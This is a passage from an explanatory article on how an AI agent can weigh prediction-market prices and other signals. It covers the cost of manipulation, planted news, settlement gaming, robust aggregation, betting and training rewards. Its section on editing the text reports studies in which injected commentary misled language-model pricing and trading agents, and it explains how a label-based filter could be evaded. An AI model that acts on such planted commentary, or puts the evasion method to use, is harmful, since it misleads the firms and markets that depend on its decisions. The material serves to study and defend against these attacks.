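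These results are compatible if correction depends on how many informed people with money are watching. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that, according to Kalshi's own study, a trader who put over a million dollars on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds. That race was heavily watched. A contract on a strike at one port would probably attract far less attention, more like the typical Manifold market, which had 27 traders.

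### What it costs to deceive an agent

The cost is easiest to calculate in an automated market, where a program always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Under a common pricing rule, the logarithmic market scoring rule, raising the price from p to q costs:

stake = b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the liquidity parameter b is 1,000, a manipulator spends $693 to move the strike contract from 40% to 70% and gets about 1,253 contracts. If 40% is the right probability, those contracts pay $501 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose $192. That loss is about 0.2% of the $100,000 decision the trade could change.

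The price needed to make the agent reroute depends on how much weight it gives the market. The table assumes that the agent averages the price with its own estimate of 40% and reroutes once the result passes 50%.

| Weight on the market | Price needed | Stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | just over 50% | $182 | $20 |
| 50% | just over 60% | $405 | $81 |
| 33% | just over 70% | $693 | $192 |
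| 20% | just over 90% | $1,792 | $751 |
| Below 17% | impossible | – | – |

Giving the market less weight makes deception more expensive, but in a market this thin every possible attack remains cheap. If the rerouting firm keeps a tenth of its $100,000 fee, its profit is $10,000. b would have to be about 52,000 before a push to 70% lost the firm that much on average.

The manipulator's expected loss may be even less than $192, because under this pricing rule someone who buys contracts and sells them back before anyone else trades recovers the whole stake, apart from fees. A manipulator who knows when the agent checks the price can push it up a minute earlier and reverse the trade a minute later. If other traders pushed the price back down to 40% every hour and the manipulator raised it again each time, the expected losses would be about $4,600 a day. That is still less than the firm's profit,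 but the attack would leave a conspicuous record.

### Planting the news

Planted news can move a price at no cost to the person who planted it, because other traders do the buying. In August 2026 an unknown company, Median Strategies, published a poll in which Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass led her opponent by about 12 points. Bass shared it, and the company then admitted it was fake. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bass's price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts on Bass within minutes, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10.

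A Kalshi spokesman told NPR that the markets "barely reacted at all" and described election markets as a filter for misinformation. The American Prospect reports a larger move on Polymarket, from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 before the hoax was revealed, though other events may have contributed to that rise. The company's two earlier fake polls, in Wisconsin and Nevada, did not visibly move prices, so the endorsement by a well-known politician may have mattered more than the numbers.

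Nobody has shown that the hoax was a trading scheme. People with knowledge of its author's Kalshi account told NPR that he had placed no bets on those races, and a Polymarket employee said he seemed to have no account there. Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, so these checks can't rule out bets by someone else.

An agent that used both the fake poll and the market price would have counted the poll twice. Checking where the poll came from would have worked better than watching the market. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left the poll out of their databases because the company behind it hadn't explained who was in charge or how it worked, and didn't answer their questions. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne admitted that a more careful hoaxer could have given plausible answers.

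### Changing what the contract pays on

A manipulator can also change the outcome that the contract measures, rather than the forecast. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A trader with a position in the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to move its price across the starting level.

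After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to 50–50 and a small push could decide the result. About a quarter of the price movement in those close finishes reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if the price had moved on real information.

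Dai and colleagues classed a window as manipulated if its late trading was among the most unusual 10%. In those windows, a side priced at 90% or more lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others.

Dai and colleagues chose those accounts by profit, so some may have been lucky. The best evidence of manipulation is that the late surge in trading largely disappeared after Polymarket changed how it settled the contract. In August, it began using an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues also found almost no effect in the fifteen-minute contract, even before the change.

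The original settlement price already took medians across many exchanges, which should protect against a false price on one of them. This didn't help much because traders quickly spread price changes from one exchange to another, so pushing the price on Binance moved it on all of them.

Contracts that settle on physical measurements can have the same weakness. NPR reported, in a story carried by the public radio station KVCR, that French police were investigating suspected tampering with a weather device after an odd bet on Polymarket. A price can mislead an agent by accurately forecasting a corrupted measurement. If a contract on a port strike settles on the first report by a named website, a false report there could make the contract pay out while the port stays open.

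### Insiders and misleading volume

Insider trading looks much like price manipulation to an outside observer, but it usually makes the price more accurate instead of less. A union official who knows that a strike is certain can profit by buying contracts on it at 40 cents, and each purchase moves the price toward 100 cents. The other traders lose money to someone with an unfair advantage, but an agent that only reads the price gets a better forecast.

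Several such cases came to light in 2026. US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Kalshi and Polymarket also caught Donald Trump's teleprompter operator profiting from the president's prepared remarks, and George Santos, a former member of Congress, betting that he would miss the State of the Union speech. Unlike the others, Santos controlled the outcome he bet on. A bet like that can give the bettor a reason to change the event, so the price may be accurate only because the bettor brought about the outcome.

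Insiders can also make market prices less accurate in the long run. Traders who keep losing to them may leave or demand wider gaps between buying and selling prices, which reduces trading and makes prices easier to move.

High trading volume doesn't show that a price reflects good information. Suppose a race ends on Tuesday but the contract doesn't settle until Friday. In between, people may trade a million dollars' worth of contracts at 99 cents, all of which counts toward the market's total volume. Those trades didn't make the earlier forecasts more accurate, and they wouldn't have stopped someone from moving the price the week before.

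Rasooly and Rozzi's results support looking at recent activity instead. In markets with above-median volume in the previous 24 hours, traders had undone about half of the push after a week, compared with 19% in the others. Total volume made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. Manipulation can also create volume. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, average volume was nearly twice as high in the session with manipulators as in the baseline session, though prices in the manipulated session contained almost no information.

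### Editing the text

An agent can misjudge a correct number because of how it is presented. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this on language models that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. An attacker edited the market data that one firm's model read, but added no instructions. Some edits changed the format of a number, such as "147 cents" for "1.47", some changed the order of the firms, and some added a sentence of commentary.

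Commentary had the largest effect. One sentence described the market as stagnating, with weakening demand, although demand in the simulation never changed. Lee and Park measured the firms' average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what they could reach by colluding.

| Model | No attack | "Stagnating" sentence | Sentence removed | Limits on pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
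| Gemma 2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

Lee and Park put neutral sentences in the same place to test whether the sentence's content mattered. None of nine comparisons between a neutral sentence and no sentence showed a clear effect. The neutral sentences together did lower profits somewhat in Llama, but the "stagnating" sentence lowered them more than five times as much. Larger models were not reliably safer, as the effect almost doubled between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, then fell in the larger ones.

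The last two columns show the defences. One defence filtered out the commentary, which brought profits much closer to normal. But it did this by deleting every line labelled "Market signal:", and the attacks all used that label. An attacker who put the same sentence elsewhere would get past the filter. The other defence told the model to keep its price within certain limits and corrected any price outside them. Losses were still large, and Claude Haiku did worse with this defence than without it.

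Lee and Park could also detect the attacks from the internal states of four open models. A simple classifier separated attacked from normal inputs perfectly in all eleven comparisons they reran. But it had learned to recognise those particular edits, not to tell a misleading comment from a useful one.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in simulated trading. Each model saw a signal of an asset's fair value along with eight pieces of commentary. With neutral commentary, 100% of orders moved the price toward the fair value. When all eight comments said the signal was 25–30% too high, that share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In markets made up only of these models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

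This attack was more direct than Lee and Park's, because the commentary also included an instruction for the models to trade on the lower value. Such misleading text could affect even an agent that never reads it. If AI traders react to the same false commentary, they move the price, and a second model that read the commentary may appear to confirm the new price.

An agent can avoid much of this risk for a probability by having ordinary software fetch the price directly from the exchange, check that it lies between 0 and 1, and convert it to a standard format. The language model then receives the number, its time and the settlement rules, but no one's interpretation of the number. The drawback is that this also removes useful commentary. "Talks have stalled" was worthless by design in Lee and Park's simulation, but it could be the most important fact about a real strike. The agent can still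 use such a claim as news, separate from the price, after checking its origin.

### Signs that a price is wrong

Suppose the strike contract jumps from 40% to 70% in an hour. The agent can first check the market's depth by adding up the offers to see how much money would bring the price back below 50%. In the automated market with b at 1,000, it would take $336. If the amount is small, manipulation would be easy, but this is only weak evidence that it happened, since most contracts are thin. It is a better reason to give the price little weight in general.

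A second exchange is a useful check if its traders form their own views. If it still shows 40%, the jump may be limited to the first exchange. But the second exchange may also have different settlement rules or slower traders, and even large exchanges often move independently from day to day. Agreement between the two is only partly reassuring, because traders can copy a false price across exchanges, as they did with Bitcoin, and a planted story can move both prices at once.

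The agent should also search for news that could explain the jump. Finding none is suspicious, but the jump could still come from an insider's purchases or from news that the agent's search engine hasn't indexed. On Polymarket, where every trade is public, the agent can check whether a few accounts did most of the buying. However, a manipulator can spread purchases across many accounts, and a few honest experts could also do most of the buying.

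Waiting for a reversal works only if traders correct the price quickly. The push in Bitcoin partly reversed within seconds, but Rasooly and Rozzi's five-point pushes lost only a quarter of their size in a week. If a 30-point push faded at that rate, the strike contract would still be above 62% after a week. An agent can compare the latest price with an average over the past week, in which a one-hour push of 30 points adds only about 0.2 points. But a genuine jump an hour ago would barely change that average either, so a gap between the two justifies investigating but not switching to the average.

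Finally, the agent can ask who gains from the decision the new price would cause. A jump just past the agent's threshold, shortly before a scheduled decision, deserves more suspicion than the same jump at a random time. But someone gains from almost every freight decision, so a motive alone is poor evidence of manipulation.

An agent can combine these signs using Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of such jumps are manipulation. The agent finds no news, which happens in 80% of manipulated jumps and 20% of genuine ones, so the chance of manipulation rises to 17%. A second exchange hasn't moved, which happens in 70% of manipulated jumps and 20% of genuine ones, so the chance rises to 42%. If the agent would fully trust a genuine price and otherwise keep its own estimate of 40%, its combined estimate is now 57%, and rerouting is still the better choice. Another sign would have to be about three times as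 likely in manipulated jumps as in genuine ones to bring the estimate below 50%. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which they often aren't. An insider's trade, for example, would tend to produce both the lack of news and the unmoved second exchange.

### Limiting the influence of any one source

The agent can combine its sources in a way that limits the damage from any one of them, without having to detect manipulation. Suppose four sources put the probability of a strike at 35%, 40%, 45% and 48%, and a manipulated market shows 99%. The average of all five is 53%, which would justify rerouting. The median is 45%. A trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, is 44%. Raising the false price to 99.9% would change neither the median nor the trimmed average.

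With few sources, the median offers less protection. In the running example, the other two estimates are 40% and 85%, so someone who controls the market price can put the median anywhere between them, on either side of the threshold. The median also fails if most of the sources depend on the manipulated one. If two more models copied the market's 99%, three of the five estimates would be false. The agent should therefore count sources that copied the same price as one source before taking a median.

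A cap limits how far one source can move the agent's log-odds. Going from 40% to 50% takes a shift of 0.405, so a cap of 0.4 would stop any source from changing the freight decision by itself. Two sources that pointed strongly toward a strike could still raise the estimate to 60%. The cap works only if the sources are separate, since one manipulator controlling both could move the log-odds by twice the cap.

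All of these methods are costly when the unusual source is right. Suppose the market's 70% is correct but no other source supports it. With the cap, the agent stays on course at an expected cost of $140,000 instead of rerouting for $100,000, so the cap costs $40,000. If the price is manipulated and the right probability is 40%, the cap saves $20,000 by preventing an unnecessary reroute. For this decision alone, the cap is worthwhile only if the chance of manipulation is above two thirds.

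Few prices are that suspicious, which is a reason not to keep a cap this tight permanently on a source with a good record. But the chance of manipulation depends partly on the agent, because manipulators choose their targets, and an agent that will reroute $100,000 of freight because of a $182 trade gives them a reason to choose it. A cap can be worth keeping because it removes that reason, especially in thin markets and for decisions that outsiders can predict. The agent can loosen the cap where moving the price would cost more than anyone could gain from the decision, and so use more of the market's information.

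## How should an agent act on a probability it only partly trusts?

Suppose the agent relies on the market alone and has discounted its 70% to 67%, because the exchange has only a short record on labour disputes. Whether 67% is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

In the freight example, each mistake costs $100,000 more than the right choice, so the threshold for rerouting is 50%. At 67%, the agent should reroute because staying on course costs $134,000 on average. Doubts about the market change this decision only if they could bring the estimate below 50%.

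### When is a check worth its price?

If the agent could check for certain whether there will be a strike, it would reroute only when necessary, at an average cost of $67,000 instead of $100,000. The check is therefore worth up to $33,000. It would be worth up to $50,000 if the estimated probability of a strike were 50%, and up to $5,000 if it were 95%.

A check is worth most when the estimate is at the threshold, even if the agent would be more uncertain at a different estimate. With the $160,000 rerouting price and 80% threshold used earlier, a perfect check would be worth $32,000 at an estimate of 80% but only $20,000 at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

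Most checks are imperfect. For an agent that puts the chance of a strike at 67%, a contact at the port who is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a strike, is worth $13,000. A contact who is right less than 67% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent's estimate would stay above 50% even if the contact predicted no strike.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) turns this calculation into a rule for buying advice. Before asking, the agent predicts the possible answers and works out what it would do after each one. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds the price. If the agent values the port contact at $13,000, give or take $9,000, the cautious estimate is $4,000, so it should pay $3,000 for the call but not $5,000.

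They tested the rule on an agent learning simple navigation tasks, with a small language model as its adviser. On one task, the agent's average reward was 0.093 if it never asked and 0.056 if it always asked, because the adviser's mistakes overrode the agent's improving policy. With the rule, the reward was 0.122, and the agent asked 75 times instead of about 3,400. On a second task, the rule brought no measurable benefit, but the agent still asked about 60 times. Asking the same number of times early in training worked about as well as letting the rule choose when to ask, so the results support asking rarely more than they support the rule's timing.

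Shihab and colleagues also treat following advice as a separate decision from requesting it. Their agent follows a suggestion only if its own cautious estimate of that action's value is close to the most optimistic estimate for any alternative. When they corrupted some of the advice, this test let through 47% of the bad advice and 65% of the good. With half of the advice corrupted, the agent did slightly better without the test, so a safeguard like this can do more harm than good.

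### Asking a person, waiting and taking a smaller step

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask a person a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that values a hidden fact by how much worse a plan could be without it. The benchmark also includes facts that wouldn't change the plan, so that asking about everything isn't mistaken for skill.

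People have limited time, and one person may supervise several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a person, or get on with other work. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 14% chance.

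An agent with other work to do may be better off asking a person early, since it can keep working while it waits. But its question might delay a more urgent one from another agent, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. In simulations, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules. In the model, the person's answers are correct. That is reasonable for "which port does the customer prefer?", but the answer to "will they strike?" is another signal to weigh.

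An agent can also get information by waiting. Suppose the dispute will be settled tomorrow, while the cargo can still be rerouted. The agent should wait unless the price of rerouting will rise above about $149,000 overnight, because if it waits, it has only a 67% chance of having to pay that price. If the ship will pass the last point where it can turn before the dispute is settled, the news will come too late to affect the decision.

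The agent could also pay for an option. If a rival port charges $8,000 to hold a berth at the $100,000 price for three days, the average cost is $75,000, provided the talks end within those three days. Rerouting half the cargo is a less attractive compromise. If costs scale with the amount of cargo, it costs $117,000 on average, but it cuts the most the company can lose by guessing wrong from $100,000 to $50,000.

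### When the average isn't enough

Suppose one source gives a probability of 67%, backed by a thousand settled forecasts. A second source also gives 67%, but the agent thinks that figure is equally likely to mean 90% or 44%. Howard (1988) argues in *Uncertainty about Probability* that, for a single event, the probability to use is the average of the values it might have. Both sources therefore justify the same freight decision, though the difference between them can matter in other situations.

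Whether a source is well tested can matter when an agent relies on it for a series of decisions. Suppose the agent gets a forecast of 67% in 20 disputes and reroutes every time. If ten or fewer end in strikes, rerouting saved nothing. This happens 9% of the time with the well-tested source, but 39% of the time with the other one, whose forecasts are either all too low or all too high. The average cost is the same with both sources. A large company might not care about the difference, but one that would go bankrupt after $1 million of needless rerouting should.

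Small errors in small probabilities also matter when the possible loss is ruinous. If a source puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, but there is a 2% chance that the source is broken and the real figure is 30%, the overall chance is about 0.7%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the source is broken.

An agent can also benefit from uncertainty if it can learn by trying. *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* compares two gambling boxes that take a $1 coin and sometimes pay $2. One pays 45% of the time. The other is equally likely to be a box that pays 90% of the time or one that never pays. In either box, the first coin has a 45% chance of paying and loses ten cents on average. The first box isn't worth playing, but a player with 100 coins who tries one in the second box and continues only if it pays gains about $35 on average. An agent can likewise try a new source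 on small decisions, where a bad result does little harm.

In the last situation, somebody else chooses what the agent sees. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a strike at 67%, and a trader offers to sell it a strike contract for 60 cents, which looks cheap. If half of such traders know nothing and always make the offer, and the other half know the outcome and offer only when there will be no strike, the offer lowers the estimate to about 50%. A manipulator who knows the agent's threshold for acting can exploit that threshold in a similar way, often very cheaply.

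### The optimizer's curse

An agent that scans many markets and bets where it disagrees most with the price tends to select its own largest mistakes. Smith and Winkler show in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that this happens even if the agent's estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so an agent that picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

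The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better. It averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures.

Suppose an agent's estimates of prediction market probabilities have errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the market prices have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The differences between the agent's estimates and the prices then have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. On average, only 9/(9 + 64), or 12%, of a difference comes from an error in the price. The table shows what happens if the agent buys the contract that looks most underpriced.

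| Contracts scanned | Apparent advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 points | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 17 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 28 points | 3.4 points |

An agent that scans more markets finds better bets, but its apparent advantage grows much faster than its real one. With 30 contracts, the real advantage is barely more than Kalshi's fee on a contract near 50 cents. Before betting, the agent should shrink every gap between its own estimate and the market price, here by 88%. It should shrink the gaps less on subjects it knows better, which can change which contract it picks. The same problem affects an agent that consults ten sources and acts on the most alarming number.

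### How much to stake

Some agents trade on markets as well as reading them. The Kelly criterion, named after John Kelly, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. Suppose a contract costs m and pays $1, and the agent believes it will pay with probability p. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its funds, each dollar it has becomes 1 + f(1 − m)/m if it wins and 1 − f if it loses. The average growth rate is:

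g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

At the best stake, a slightly larger f adds as much growth from wins as it removes through losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

p(1 − m)/(m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Solving for f gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m). If a strike contract costs 60 cents and the agent's estimate is 70%, it should stake 25% of its funds. If p is below m, it should stake (m − p)/m of its funds on "no" instead.

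The formula takes p as the agent's final opinion, but the market price m is also evidence about the strike. Averaging the agent's 70% and the market's 60% in log-odds gives 65%, which reduces the stake to about 13%. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that the common practice of fractional Kelly does almost the same thing. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m. An agent that stakes half the Kelly amount is therefore acting as if the chance of a strike were 65%, and stakes 12.5%.

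The next table shows how fast the agent's money would grow per bet, depending on the true probability.

| True probability | Full Kelly (25%) | Half Kelly (12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| 65% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| 60% | −2.2% | −0.5% |

If the agent's 70% is right, half Kelly gives up about a quarter of the growth. If the truth is halfway between the agent's estimate and the price, full Kelly earns nothing. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain why by showing that each result multiplies a full-Kelly bettor's wealth by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. The bettor therefore makes money in the long run only by forecasting better than the market, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

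Writers disagree about whether uncertainty about p is a reason to bet less. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, say it is, because the Kelly formula treats an estimate as the true probability. In the discussion of *Never go full Kelly*, a Bayesian objects that p is already an average over everything the bettor is unsure of. Both can be right, depending on how the agent arrived at p. An agent that plugs in a raw estimate should bet less, but one that has already discounted its sources, allowed for the price and corrected for the optimizer's curse would be counting the same doubts twice if it also halved its stake.

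An agent also has a reason to bet less even when it fully trusts its probabilities. With many small bets, a full-Kelly bettor whose probabilities are correct has about a 50% chance of losing half its starting money at some point. For half Kelly, the chance is about one in eight.

An agent may not know how much weight to give its own opinion relative to the market price. In theory, fully rational traders would give their own opinions none, since the price would already reflect everything that any of them knows. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a forecasting contest in which 99.7% of participants did worse than the plain average of all entries. They suggest that the agent start with equal weight on its own forecast and the market price, then shift the weight as results arrive, as the Hedge algorithm does. The agent then loses at most half of its money, however bad its forecasts are.

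### Using a prediction with a guarantee

Sometimes an agent has no record from which to calculate a discount. Computer scientists have studied how to use a prediction in that case while limiting the damage if it is wrong. Their standard example is the ski rental problem, in which a skier has to choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how long the season will last.

If the strike goes ahead and the freight company needs trucks until the port reopens, it faces the same choice. Renting costs $1,000 a day, and buying costs $20,000. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 19 days and buy on the 20th, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. If a model predicts a ten-day strike and the agent trusts it, the agent keeps renting. If the strike then lasts 100 days, the company pays $100,000 instead of $20,000, and the loss has no upper limit because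 each further day adds $1,000.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) proposes a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the model predicts a strike of at least b days, where b is the purchase price divided by the daily rent, the agent buys on day λb. Otherwise it waits until day b/λ to buy. The agent pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong.

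| λ | Buys on day (long strike predicted) | Buys on day (short strike predicted) | Limit if right | Limit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 100 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

With λ at 0.5 and a correct prediction of a long strike, the company rents for nine days and then buys, spending $29,000 instead of the $20,000 it would have spent by buying at once. The rule does worst when the prediction is wrong and the strike ends on day ten, just after the purchase. The company has then spent $29,000, when renting throughout would have cost $10,000. Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no rule with a fixed purchase day can improve one limit without worsening the other. Choosing the day at random does better on average, lowering the limit for a correct prediction from 1.5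 to about 1.27 when λ is 0.5.

λ expresses how much the agent trusts the source overall, so it can't distinguish a confident prediction from a hesitant one. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, use a calibrated probability v that the strike will last more than b days. If v is 80% or less, the agent follows the rule for no prediction. Above that, it rents for b√((1 − v)/v) days before buying, which is about seven days at 90% and two at 99%. Its cost is then at most 1.8 times the best possible on average, whatever v is. If the source's probabilities could be off by ten points, the agent should wait about nine days at 90% instead of seven.

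Shen and colleagues compare this with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For a yes-or-no question, the set usually contains both answers unless one is nearly certain, so it would not distinguish a forecast of 70% from one of 85%.

These guarantees limit the ratio between the agent's cost and the cost of the best choice in hindsight. An agent that follows them may pay more on average than one that minimises expected cost, so *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds average cost as a third goal. The guarantees also don't carry over to the original freight decision, because if there is no strike, the best choice costs nothing and any spending on rerouting makes the ratio infinite.

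### Actions that change the price or the event

The Kelly formula assumes that the agent can buy as much as it wants at the current price. In the automated market described earlier, with a liquidity parameter of 1,000, an agent that spent 25% of its $10,000 when the price was 60 cents would push the price to about 97 cents. It would do better to stop buying well before the price reached its own estimate, and it shouldn't treat the price rise it caused as new evidence of a strike.

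Acting on a forecast can also change the probability of the event. Suppose the company is so large that rerouting its ships would weaken the union's position and reduce the chance of a strike from 70% to 45%. Traders who expect it to reroute will price the contract at 45 cents. If the agent reads this as a 45% risk and stays on course, the risk returns to 70% and the expected loss is $140,000. The agent needs the probability of a strike if it stays on course.

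A conditional market seems to provide this kind of number. Traders bet on an outcome given some decision, and the exchange refunds every bet if that decision isn't made. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices show how often the outcome accompanies the decision, rather than what the decision causes.

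Suppose an agent advises the port's employers on whether to raise their pay offer. Half of disputes are tense and half are calm, and a higher offer lowers the chance of a strike by 20 percentage points in either kind.

| | Tense disputes | Calm disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike with a higher offer | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a strike without one | 80% | 30% |
| How often employers raise the offer | 90% | 10% |

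Employers mostly raise their offers in tense disputes, so strikes follow 55% of higher offers and 35% of unchanged ones. If employers can tell whether a dispute is tense but traders can't, accurate conditional prices for a strike will be 55 cents with a higher offer and 35 cents with an unchanged one. An agent that took the difference as the effect of raising the offer would advise against it. But strikes would occur in 35% of disputes if employers always raised the offer, and in 55% if they never did.

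Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market on whether each of two coins will land heads, where only the coin with the higher price is flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. If traders may find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth more than one on A. If B always lands heads, the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, it isn't flipped, and the buyer gets a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when a user set up this market, the price of B rose to about 90%.

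Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in this example are badly biased, but argues that this happens only when new information arrives between the price and the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision just before making it. If the right moment is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests rejecting about 5% of approved changes at random. This improves estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

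Even without late information, traders may have reasons to distort prices. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the organiser always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some of these markets, a fully informed trader can profit by getting the organiser to choose a worse option.

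Choosing at random addresses both the distortion and the bias, for the same reason that medical researchers assign treatments at random. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings would hold up if somebody repeated the study. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, traders on the selected studies receive 20 times the usual payoff, so honest forecasts remain the most profitable. To use such a market, the employers would occasionally have to make the worse offer on purpose.

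Few organisations will do that, so most conditional prices an agent finds will come from ordinary markets. Dynomight recommends treating them like any other observational statistics. The agent can ask what the decision-maker probably knows that traders don't. If the employers have seen the union's private strike vote and the traders haven't, the gap between 55 and 35 cents is weak evidence of what a higher offer would do.

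## Can an agent be trained to rely on signals in proportion to their worth?

Developers can calculate how much an agent should discount each signal, or they can train its language model to weigh signals well by itself. Most attempts at such training use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns about outside signals therefore depends on how developers score its answers.

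### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the agent believes the chance of a strike is p and reports r. Its expected Brier score splits into two terms, just as a source's average squared error did earlier:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's report r affects only the first term, which is zero when r equals p, so honesty gives the lowest expected score, which is the best. An agent that believes 67% expects a score of 0.221 if it says 67%, 0.25 if it says 50% and 0.33 if it says 100%. Some other error measures lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.44 for saying 67% and 0.33 for saying 100%.

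The Brier score also measures how useful a probability is for decisions. Suppose an agent faces decisions with thresholds t spread evenly from 0 to 1, where acting needlessly incurs a loss of t and failing to act when action is needed incurs a loss of 1 − t. Its average loss is then half its Brier score. Training on the score prepares an agent for all these thresholds, including the 50% threshold in the freight decision.

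Developers turn the score into a reward by negating it. The best report is the probability of the event given everything in the prompt. If the prompt includes a market price, the model gets the highest reward by giving that price the weight it deserves, so in principle the model needs no separate reward for weighing signals.

Small errors are hard to detect because chance also affects a model's score. Suppose a market's 70% should be read as 67%. A model that copies the 70% loses only 0.0009 per question on average, and it takes about 3,900 independent questions for that loss to exceed two standard deviations of chance variation. A model that moves to 70% because of a worthless source, when it should have stayed at 40%, loses 0.09 per question on average, and reaches the same threshold after about 43 questions. A model trained on outcomes can therefore learn to ignore a useless source much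 faster than it can learn a precise discount.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

A model that answers questions needs a reward for being right as well as for stating its confidence accurately. Ordinary training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer. Rewarding calibration alone would be worse, because the model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

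Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

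The same approach fails with a logarithmic penalty, even though that rule is also proper. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. A deliberate error would have the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that a proper rule with a bounded penalty avoids this problem.

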